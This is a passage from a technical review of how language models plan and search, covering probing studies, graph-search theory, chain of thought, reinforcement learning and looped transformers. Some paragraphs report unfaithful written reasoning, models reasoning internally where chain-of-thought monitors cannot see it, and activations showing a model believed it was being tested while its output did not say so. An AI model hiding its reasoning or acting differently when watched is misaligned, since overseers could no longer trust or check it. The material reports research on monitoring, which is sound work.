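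Earlier studies had similar results. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Pal and colleagues could predict what the small model GPT-2 would output four tokens later, but only from some layers. Wu and colleagues found little information about future tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how widely models plan as well as how far. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and calculated how much one code reveals about another:

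I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This quantity, mutual information, is zero when A and B are unrelated. If A summarizes the activations before the answer and B summarizes those at a later token, a high value suggests that the model has already computed something relevant to that token. Summarizing the activations discards a lot of detail, so the values are mainly useful for comparisons within one experiment.

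The horizon was longer in tasks that required it, while in text governed by local grammar the information was concentrated near the next token. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made it only modestly less short-sighted. The activations also kept information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to write. A network that searches would need such alternatives, but a network could also keep them without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

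### Looking ahead on a graph

Researchers have little control over how much planning a poem requires, but they can set the exact number of steps in a task that uses a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way links. The prompt lists the links and names a start and a target, and the model has to write a path between them.

In 2024 Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues reverse-engineered a small six-layer transformer that had learned to find paths in trees. The network starts from the target and works backwards. Each layer looks up the link that leads into the current node and copies that link's origin, so the network climbs about one level per layer. For longer paths, it works out several fragments in parallel at other token positions and joins them. Because every node in a tree has at most one link leading into it, the network can plan a whole path backwards without comparing alternatives.

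General graphs have junctions in both directions. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on such graphs and found that they could learn to search if the training examples were well chosen. For each node, the network keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor letting the networks write out their search step by step fixed this.

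*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) examines how many layers a transformer needs for depth-first search when it writes one node per forward pass. The search follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, and from a dead end it goes back to the last junction with an untried branch. Two layers are enough. With only one layer, on densely linked graphs, the amount of information that layer must deliver to a single token would grow at least as fast as the square of the number of nodes.

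With k layers, for k of 3 or more, a transformer can also look

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead before it picks a branch. That is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. The number grows quickly because each extra layer doubles the range. If every node already has a record of what lies within four steps, combining its record with those of the nodes four steps away covers eight.

For example, suppose S leads to A and B, A leads to C, and B leads to the target T. A three-layer network can look two steps ahead, so at S it can detect that B leads to T, and it writes S, B, T. A two-layer network can't look that far ahead. If it tries A first, it can still reach T by writing out the extra steps, as S, A, C, A, S, B, T.

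By this formula, 20 layers could look more than 130,000 steps ahead, so width is a tighter limit than depth on graphs of this kind. Exact depth-first search must track which nodes it has visited, which takes at least about one bit per node, and the construction uses activations whose length grows with the number of nodes. Chess is harder still because the prompt doesn't list the possible positions. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a network that looked three moves ahead in full would have to generate 27,000 lines itself.

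The theorem on look-ahead also shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them. Ma and Sojoudi proved that, given a suitable set of examples, training can succeed for the two-layer search and that the learned search carries over to new graphs. For deeper look-ahead, the experiments of Saparov and colleagues are a better guide to what training finds in practice, and they suggest that learning gets harder on larger graphs.

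### Search spread over text

In the depth-first example, the text works as memory that every later pass can read. It records which nodes the network has visited and how to get back to the last junction. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two benefits for chain of thought in general, which helps a model keep track of intermediate results and carry out steps in order. The paper adds that the written steps may contain errors or justifications made up after the fact.

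A chain of thought normally follows a single line of text, which makes it hard to recover from an early mistake. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which an outside program keeps several partial solutions, scores them and extends the better ones. Where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, studies of systems based on Monte Carlo tree search commonly report gains of 10–40% over always taking the model's most likely token.

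Wei and colleagues point out that a reward used to guide a search affects only the problem at hand, while a reward used in reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. This is the difference between direct and amortized optimization. Each can improve the other, as in AlphaZero, when developers train a model on solutions found by search.

A model can also do the branching itself, within one long text, by trying an approach, rejecting it and returning to an earlier point. Two projects in 2024 trained models to do this using records of searches run by other programs.

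Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta built Searchformer by running A* on mazes and Sokoban puzzles and writing out each run as a sequence of tokens. The sequence records every position A* adds to its list, every position it picks to extend, and finally the solution. They trained a transformer to produce the whole sequence, then sampled several sequences for each puzzle and kept those that reached an optimal solution in fewer steps. They trained the model again on these shorter sequences, and each round of this training moved some of the work of search into the weights. The final model found an optimal solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from.

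In *Stream of Search*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 2 and a target of 24, a player who starts with 5 × 7 = 35 can't reach 24 with the remaining 3 and 2, and must backtrack. Starting with 3 × 7 = 21 works, since 21 + 5 − 2 = 24.

The training texts recorded this sort of trial and error, including dead ends and searches that never reached the target. A model trained on them solved about 25 percentage points more problems than one trained only on correct solutions. The researchers then trained it further on its own successful attempts, and in a second version rewarded short searches as well as correct ones. The improved models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems.

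### How rewards produce checking and backtracking

Reasoning models learn similar habits without transcripts from a search program. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the final answer, and the weights move by

w ← w + α · (r − r̄) · ∂ log p(text) / ∂w

where r is the reward for this attempt, r̄ the average reward and p(text) the probability the model gave to everything it wrote. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a check of the working, and that 60% of those are right, against 40% of the others. The average reward is 0.5, so attempts with a check score 0.1 above average and the rest 0.1 below. Training makes checks more common, although no programmer has rewarded checking.

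In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps during training that rewarded correct answers and a required format. The model's score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already. In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models on Countdown in the same way. Qwen, which already sometimes checked its work and backtracked, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama, which rarely did, reached about 30%. After brief training on texts that showed these habits, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Texts with wrong answers worked nearly as well as texts with right ones, so the models had learned the habits rather than particular solutions.

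### Searching or reciting

A model that writes "wait, that fails, go back" may be searching, or it may be repeating phrases that tend to come before correct answers. These possibilities overlap, because a search procedure is itself a learned pattern. The important questions are whether the written steps keep track of the problem and whether the answer depends on them.

Some experiments suggest that the dependence can be weak. In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained some transformers on mazes paired with written A* searches, and others on mazes paired with searches from different mazes. The mismatched searches could not have guided the solution, yet the second group did about as well as the first, and better on some unfamiliar mazes. The extra tokens must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the network more passes. However, these were small networks trained for one task, and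 nobody had rewarded them for writing useful text.

Language models can also settle on an answer before they write the reasoning for it, in which case the text contains no search, even if it reads like one. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Maar and colleagues treat this as implicit planning, because the answer shapes the steps that are supposed to lead to it.

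A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into some chains of thought and cut others short. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning. The models tested predate those trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

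Rodríguez Salgado's maze results are some of the better evidence that the models of 2026 plan across many passes. GPT-5.5 did so much better when it reasoned first that much of its success clearly depended on the reasoning, and what the Claude models wrote looks like search over text. Nobody tested whether a model was using its written map by changing a cell in the middle of a transcript and checking whether the later moves changed to match.

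Practice with search can also turn into recall. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved models' results on a single attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when both versions had hundreds of attempts at each. In the models they tested, the training had mostly made good lines of reasoning turn up in fewer attempts, which amortizes the search itself.

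### What interpretability can settle for frontier models

Researchers would need to look inside the largest models to find out which of the models' written steps matter and how much the models plan without writing. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, can't yet do this in full. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Smith describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

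One of Lindsey's reasons is directly relevant to search. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A transcript that shows no search is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't search, and this evidence gets weaker as models do more within each pass.

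Newer tools read specific information from a model's activations instead of tracing a whole mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the activations encoded a belief that the model was being tested but the output didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved way to read the intermediate results that a model uses as it reasons.

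Tools that translate activations into text might show that a model represents a particular plan, much as the transcoder showed "rabbit" at the line break. To show search, researchers would also have to find several candidates, a process that scores them, and evidence that the scores affect the choice. Failing to find these would be only weak evidence against search, since the transcoder found planned words in only half of the poems. Lindsey's team uses these activation-to-text tools as a basis for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

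Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. If so, the parts of a frontier model may be easier to study than most researchers have assumed. Even if researchers knew what the parts represent, they would still have to find out how the parts interact. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled most of the 96 channels in their Sokoban network but still can't explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

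## Looped networks and computation that can be extended

A language model can write out its reasoning when a problem takes more steps than its layers provide. A looped network can instead run some of its layers again before it produces the next token, much as the Sokoban network does before each move. Looping loosens the limit on serial computation that makes search within a single pass difficult, provided that training produces a block of layers that uses the extra runs well.

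### The parts of a loop

For an input x, a looped network computes

h(t+1) = R( h(t), e(x) ) for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

output = C( h(T) )

Here e is an encoder that turns the input into activations, R is the shared block of layers, h(t) is the state of the activations after t loops, and C is a readout that turns the final state into an answer. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* for Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights. Its encoder and readout have two layers each and run once, while the shared block has four layers. The starting state h(0) is random noise, which makes the block more likely to reach the same result from any starting point.

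The block receives the encoded input again at every loop because repeated updates can otherwise erase it. For example, take a block that works on a single number, with R(h, x) = 0.5h + 0.5x. With x = 8 and h(0) = 0, the loop gives 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and approaches 8. If x is only the starting value, the rule becomes h ← 0.5h, and the loop gives 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and approaches 0, as it would for any other x.

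During training, Geiping and colleagues drew a new random number of loops for each small batch of text, so the block couldn't come to depend on a fixed number of loops. The draws averaged 32, with most below that and a few far above it.

Backpropagation calculates gradients by working backwards through the network's steps, using the stored activations from each one, so its memory use grows with the number of loops. Huginn's training used truncated backpropagation, which went back through only the last eight loops. The encoder still learned at every training step because its output enters each of those eight loops.

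A halting rule decides when to stop. Huginn can stop when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.0005, and needs no extra training to do so. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, instead trained a gate for their Ouro models. After loop t, the gate gives a probability λ(t) of stopping, assuming that the model hasn't stopped already. The model stops at the first loop n for which

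1 − (1 − λ(1)) · (1 − λ(2)) · … · (1 − λ(n)) ≥ q

where the user chooses q. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so the model stops after two loops for q = 0.5 and after three for q = 0.7.

Such a gate can easily end up always using every loop. If it favours late loops, they get more of the training and improve, which leads the gate to favour them even more. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a term that rewarded spread-out stopping times. They later froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably lower the loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gated model scored 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% for four loops every time.

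### Four layers run eight times

Looping saves memory for weights but not time. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) count 12d² weights in a transformer layer with d activations per token, and about two arithmetic operations per token for each weight a layer uses. With d = 2,048, a layer has about 50 million weights. The table compares a looped four-layer block to 32 distinct layers. It leaves out the encoder, the readout and the small amount of computation needed to feed the input back in.

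| | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run 8 times | 32 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Memory for weights, at 2 bytes each | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Effective depth (layers run in sequence) | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Operations per token | 0.4 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Cache per token of text | 33 KB | 262 KB | 262 KB |
| Depth after training | Fixed | Adjustable | Fixed |

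The cache holds two lists of numbers per layer for every earlier token, which attention reads when the model produces later ones. In a simple implementation each loop needs its own cache, so the looped network saves no memory on the cache. Zhu and colleagues found that when Ouro kept only the last loop's cache while writing its answer, its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, hardly changed, at 78.9%. Keeping only the first loop's cache cut the score to 18.7%. The model still needed all four caches for the prompt.

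In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026) measured the trade-off in complete models. Their largest looped model had 62% fewer weights and used 59% less peak memory than an ordinary one, but took 10% longer to generate text.

### From adaptive computation time to overthinking

The idea is much older than these language models. In 2016 Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network learn how many steps to spend on each input. Universal Transformers, from Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues in 2018, repeated one transformer block and used a similar rule to stop at a different depth for each token. Deep equilibrium models, introduced by Shaojie Bai and colleagues in 2019, don't run a set number of loops. They solve for a fixed point, a state that the block leaves unchanged:

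h* = R( h*, e(x) )

They also calculate the gradients from that state alone, which avoids storing the steps that led to it.

Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for longer. Their tasks included mazes and prefix sums. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 1 at each position where the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 where it is even, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The networks solved larger problems with extra loops, but running them for too long could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

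Arpit Bansal and colleagues called this failure overthinking and proposed a remedy in 2022. They fed the problem back in at every loop so that the network always had access to it. They also ran the network for a random number of loops without training on them, then trained it to make progress from the resulting state. This discourages the block from behaving differently depending on the loop number and encourages steps that help from any starting point. Huginn's repeated input and random loop counts come from this line of work.

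### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens, after two failed attempts. In the first, the activations became almost identical for every token in a text. In the second, the block learned to ignore its previous state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. They fixed both problems by changing the normalization layers, which rescale the activations, and using a much lower learning rate.

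With 32 loops, Huginn's eight stored layers have an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The shared block has about 1.5 billion weights, so each token takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. The gains from more loops depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, with written reasoning, the model solved none of the problems with one loop and about 42% with 32. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, it scored 84.8% with four loops and 93.6% with 16, and did no better with 32. On WinoGrande, which tests understanding of what pronouns refer to, its score rose only from 55.2% with four loops to 59.4% with 32.

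The number of useful loops also depended on the prompt. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but after about 32 when it included 25 to 50 solved examples. The paper describes accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, as close to its peak after eight loops, but its own results table gives 45% at eight loops and 65% at 32.

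The researchers also trained a version that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved about 10% of GSM8K and the single-pass version about 2%. Both had the same number of weights and the same amount of training data, but the looped model used about 14 times as much computation per token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn did significantly better on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning than when it only ran more loops.

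Ouro came from researchers at ByteDance and several universities, who trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens. It repeats its whole stack of layers and does not feed the input back in. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, but the loss became unstable, so they continued with four. They tested the finished models with one to eight loops (scores in per cent):

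| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4 billion weights | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| OlympiadBench, 2.6 billion | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024, 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 39.0 |

OlympiadBench and AIME consist of competition problems, and for these rows the researchers used a version trained to write out its reasoning. Scores peak at or near the trained number of loops and then fall, which is another case of overthinking. The fall is much steeper on the competition problems. One possible reason is that a written solution can run to thousands of tokens, so slightly worse predictions at each token can make a serious error somewhere in the solution much more likely.

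To find out where the gains come from, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and measured how much they memorized. Models with and without loops stored about 2 bits per weight, so looping didn't help them hold more facts, but it did help them combine facts. In another test, the models had to evaluate nested sums and products modulo 23 without writing intermediate steps. For example, 5 × 6 + 7 is 37, or 14 modulo 23. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer network was right 11.0% of the time when run once and 92.2% when looped four times. A network with 12 distinct layers was right 34.8% of the time, although it had the same effective depth as the looped network and more weights.

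Ouro's comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret. The smaller Ouro scored 82.4% on MATH500, another set of competition problems, while Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 59.6%. Qwen3-4B did better on MMLU, however. The two models learned from different data, and Ouro's last main stage of training used a lot of worked mathematics and code.

Zhu and colleagues gained little from further reinforcement learning, partly because standard software is built for models that use the same number of layers for every token. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes a later method that also rewards the intermediate loops. With this method, the larger Ouro solved 26.7% of the 2026 AIME problems, while Qwen3-4B solved 3.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, though Ouro used substantially more computation per token.

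### What theory says depth buys

If a prompt describes 1,024 shuffles of a few cups and asks where a ball ends up, following the ball takes 1,024 sequential steps. But neighbouring shuffles can be combined in pairs, which leaves 512 shuffles after one round, 256 after two, and one after ten. Doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round. Every round uses the same operation, so a looped block could in principle carry out the whole procedure.

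Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows logarithmically with input length can tell whether two points in a graph are connected and can recognize any regular language, a class of problems that includes tracking the state of a system with a fixed number of states. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of every length. The paper also reports that the depth needed to train transformers successfully on regular languages closely matched the theory.

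In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues compare looped transformers with chain of thought, which they treat as a loop that adds one token per round. A looped transformer updates activations at every position in each round. By blocking some of those updates, it can in theory simulate a written chain of thought. The two still differ in memory, because extra loops don't leave text for later steps to read.

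A looped network that always runs four times has a fixed depth too. To get the benefit that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, it has to run more loops on longer inputs and still work when it does. Ouro's scores fall when it runs more than four loops, which shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well repeated layers replace distinct ones. They trained 116 models, each with an effective depth of 20 layers, and fitted the formula

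L = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

L is the loss on new text, D the number of training tokens, N₂ the number of weights in the block that runs r times, and N₁ the number of other weights. The remaining letters are fitted constants. Running a block r times would be as good as having r distinct blocks if φ were 1, while repeating the block would add nothing if φ were 0.

The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.53. Looping a block eight times therefore multiplies the value of its weights by 8^0.46, or about 2.6. By this measure, the four-layer block in the earlier table is worth about ten distinct layers but takes as much compute to run as 32. In the paper's example, a model with 410 million weights and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

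The value of φ depends on the design and the training method. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, probably because the early loops got a weaker learning signal. The loss still improved, because the computation saved was used to train on more text. Passing two parallel sets of activations between loops, and letting the network learn how to mix them, raised φ to 0.65.

These figures measure how well the models predict ordinary text, and the models were too small to show consistent differences in reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues note that when Saunshi's team compared models with equal computation, looped models had a higher loss and did worse on factual knowledge, but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning.

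Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, found a similar split in larger models trained on 336 billion tokens. The looped models stored 28 layers and had an effective depth of 112. One repeated the whole stack four times, as Ouro does. The other repeated only its middle 12 layers, eight times, as in Huginn. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | 28 layers, run once | Whole stack looped | Middle layers looped | 112 distinct layers |
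|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 21.3 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 42.1 |

Looping the middle layers closed 94% of the performance gap between models with 28 and 112 distinct layers on GSM8K, but only 25% on TriviaQA. This agrees with Ouro's biography experiment, since storing facts requires weights and looping doesn't add any.

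Feeding the input back in at every loop raised the middle-loop model's HumanEval+ score by 5.5 points but lowered its MATH500 score by 3.6. Starting from random noise did not consistently help, but the researchers did not test whether it helps when the model runs more loops than it was trained with. They have not yet repeated the training from other random starting weights, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

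### Why LoopCoder-v2 stops at one extra loop

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained four versions of a coding model with 7 billion weights, each on 18 trillion tokens. The versions ran the model's block one, two, three or four times. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 43.0% with one run to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three and 22.4% with four.

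The model uses a parallel design that avoids most of the usual delay. In an ordinary loop, a token's second round starts from that token's own state after the first round. In LoopCoder-v2 it starts from the previous token's state, plus the current token's original encoding:

input to loop r at token i = e(xᵢ) + h(r−1) at token i − 1

The second loop for one token can therefore run at the same time as the first loop for the next, and extra loops add little time. The later loops also share the first loop's cache, along with a short window of recent activations.

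The disadvantage is that every extra loop starts from a state computed for the wrong token. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that this mismatch stays about the same size from loop to loop. They argue that the benefit of each loop shrinks after the second, until the mismatch outweighs it. Consistent with this, the second loop changed attention the most, and the activations became less varied after it.

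The explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. The paper reports that the mismatch is 30 to 45 times as large as the benefit, but it measures the mismatch as a distance between activations and the benefit as a change in the output probabilities, so the ratio has no clear meaning. The change in output probabilities also shrinks less than the argument suggests. In the four-loop model it was 1.75 in the second loop, 1.32 in the third and 1.58 in the fourth, though the researchers attribute the last figure to the model preparing its output. Training the same model with ordinary loops would be a more direct test. Huginn's gains at 32 loops suggest that the limit of one extra loop is specific to this design.

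The loop also worked well with written reasoning. A two-loop version trained to write out its reasoning scored 62.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 35.4% without it.

### Running past the trained number of loops

Overthinking is partly a problem of stability. The one-number block R(h, x) = 0.5h + 0.5x has a fixed point at h = x, and each loop halves the distance to it. The block R(h, x) = 1.1h − 0.1x has the same fixed point, but each loop increases any error by 10%. An error grows to about 1.5 times its original size after four loops and about 117 times after 50, so a test that stopped at four loops might not reveal the problem.

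In a real network, the Jacobian J takes the place of the multiplier. It is a table of how much each activation after a loop depends on each activation before it. Small errors near a fixed point die out if the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, first studied small networks that added four-digit numbers. The position of the normalization step mattered most. Normalizing before each layer's calculation let the activations grow from loop to loop until the answers were wrong. The activations stayed bounded when normalization came after the calculation, but they settled into states that also gave wrong answers. Using random loop counts helped but did not solve the problem.

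The researchers then combined random loop counts with a penalty on ‖Jv‖², where v estimates the direction in which errors grow fastest. With this method, the adding network stayed at 100% accuracy however many loops it ran. On GSM8K, the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro scored 80.1% with four loops and 60.1% with eight after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 82.0% and 74.5% with the new method. The method therefore reduced the damage from extra loops on mathematics but did not make them useful. Stability alone can't make extra loops useful, because a network that stops changing after four loops is stable but doesn't improve with a fifth.

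Another approach is to loop only where it helps. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) added loops to an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, through further training. With the same total computation per answer, versions built like Ouro and Huginn did worse on AIME problems than the ordinary model. In the Ouro version, the second loop made almost no difference to the prediction for 52% of tokens and made it worse for 22%.

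You et al. therefore trained a small extra network to decide after every loop whether the current token should have another. They trained it on whether one more loop lowered the loss, and trained the main model at the same time so that it adapted to stopping at different depths. With up to eight loops, the average score on ten tests rose from 37.7% to 42.5%, for 2.4 times the computation per token. On AIME problems, the adaptive model beat the ordinary model's best score by about 3.4 points with equal total computation. Its advantage there grew from 2.8 points with a maximum of two loops to 3.9 with a maximum of eight, while the existing looped designs largely levelled off.

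## What the extra iterations compute

Extra loops can raise a network's accuracy, but researchers can't tell from the gain alone what the loops do. The network might be searching, or it might be correcting a rough answer much as a deeper network without loops would. Four hypotheses predict different activations partway through a run and different behavior on harder inputs and in runs longer than those in training.

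| Hypothesis | Intermediate readouts | Harder inputs | More loops than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over candidates | Rival answers appear and the worse ones disappear | Problems with more dead ends need more loops | More problems get solved, because the network tries more candidates |
| A known algorithm, run step by step | Partial results appear in the algorithm's order | The number of loops grows with the number of steps | Larger problems get solved, except where the algorithm itself fails |
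| Settling to a fixed point | The readout stops changing | Settling may take longer | Nothing changes, whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Polishing a first guess | A rough final answer appears early and improves gradually | The first guess is worse, so later loops matter more | Small gains at best, and possibly damage |

The hypotheses overlap. Settling describes how the activations move rather than what they compute. Activations can also stop changing because a search or an algorithm has finished, so a fixed point doesn't rule out any of the other three hypotheses.

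### Larger mazes and different mazes

The best evidence for a step-by-step algorithm comes from mazes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two networks that other researchers had trained only on 9-by-9 mazes. DT-Net, from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), repeats a block of layers, while PI-Net solves for a fixed point. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller sizes but got worse above 59 by 59.

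Every training maze started at a dead end and had no circular paths. When the start had more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net, and extra iterations didn't help. Accuracy fell much more steeply on mazes with circular paths, where DT-Net's output stopped changing after 30 iterations.

DT-Net's mistakes suggest that its thousands of iterations approximate dead-end filling, an algorithm that never compares two routes. Both leave the whole circular path in their answers. Across 143,000 mazes, their outputs matched 98.8% of the time, including many cases where both were wrong. However, DT-Net has trouble with an open start, while dead-end filling does not.

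Knutson and colleagues then retrained the network with a few circular paths in its data. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but the network got worse at larger mazes, and the researchers could not match its new behaviour to any algorithm.

The maze results also count against a strict version of the fixed-point hypothesis. PI-Net always settled into a single state, but DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, and its answers were still correct. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) uses the looser idea of an attractor, a stable pattern of states that the network ends up in. Extra iterations help if the network can reach an attractor that decodes to the right answer, but some attractors decode to wrong ones.

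### Looking for steps inside Huginn

A network that works out 2 × 3 + 1 step by step should compute 6 before 7. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for this order in Huginn, which had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers ran 16 loops and read the activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes them through Huginn's last two layers.

On 67 problems that Huginn solved, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result ahead. In most cases, the intermediate result overtook it around the sixth loop, for unknown reasons. The final result's early lead is more consistent with Huginn refining an answer than calculating it step by step. However, Huginn solved only 19% of the full set of problems, and it may have memorized the answers to these 67 instead of calculating them.

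The decoded content also depended on the layer. At the fourth looped layer, the logit lens decoded the output as words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same activations as digits. Failing to find steps in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't compute them.

Huginn's GSM8K scores also suggest, though less directly, that its loops don't replace a written chain of thought. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of the problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and it did no better with 256. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring. If the loops had replaced written reasoning, the gap should have been much smaller.

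Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that activations settled quickly in Huginn and two other looped models. In Ouro they kept drifting, which fits its loss of accuracy beyond four loops. In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point, so the activations went through the same cycle in every loop. This would explain why Huginn's fourth layer always reads differently from its first. In most of the models, each loop also repeated the stages of an ordinary network, from combining information across tokens to refining the next-token prediction.

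### What one loop passes to the next

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a readout that allows for the computation still to come. They measured how small changes in the activations h at one point affect the activations h′ at a later point, and averaged this over 1,000 passages of text:

J = E[ ∂h′ / ∂h ]

readout = output layer( J h )

Ouro was given the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The first loop read as "boots" and "footwear", the second as "Italy", and the last two kept "Italy". For an easier question, whose answer was Paris, "Paris" was the top prediction by the end of the first loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared from the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth. Harder questions took more loops, and some intermediate results appeared before the answer.

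In another version of the riddle, about the currency before 2002, "euro" was most prominent in the second loop. It then faded as "Italy" grew stronger, and Ouro correctly answered "lira". This looks somewhat like a search rejecting a candidate, but Wang and Reid did not test whether Ouro compares the two answers.

Ouro also rebuilds much of its intermediate content in every loop. When Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in the second loop alone, the answer changed to match in 21% of trials. Replacing it in all three remaining loops raised the rate to 38%. After the single-loop replacement, later loops often restored the original answer.

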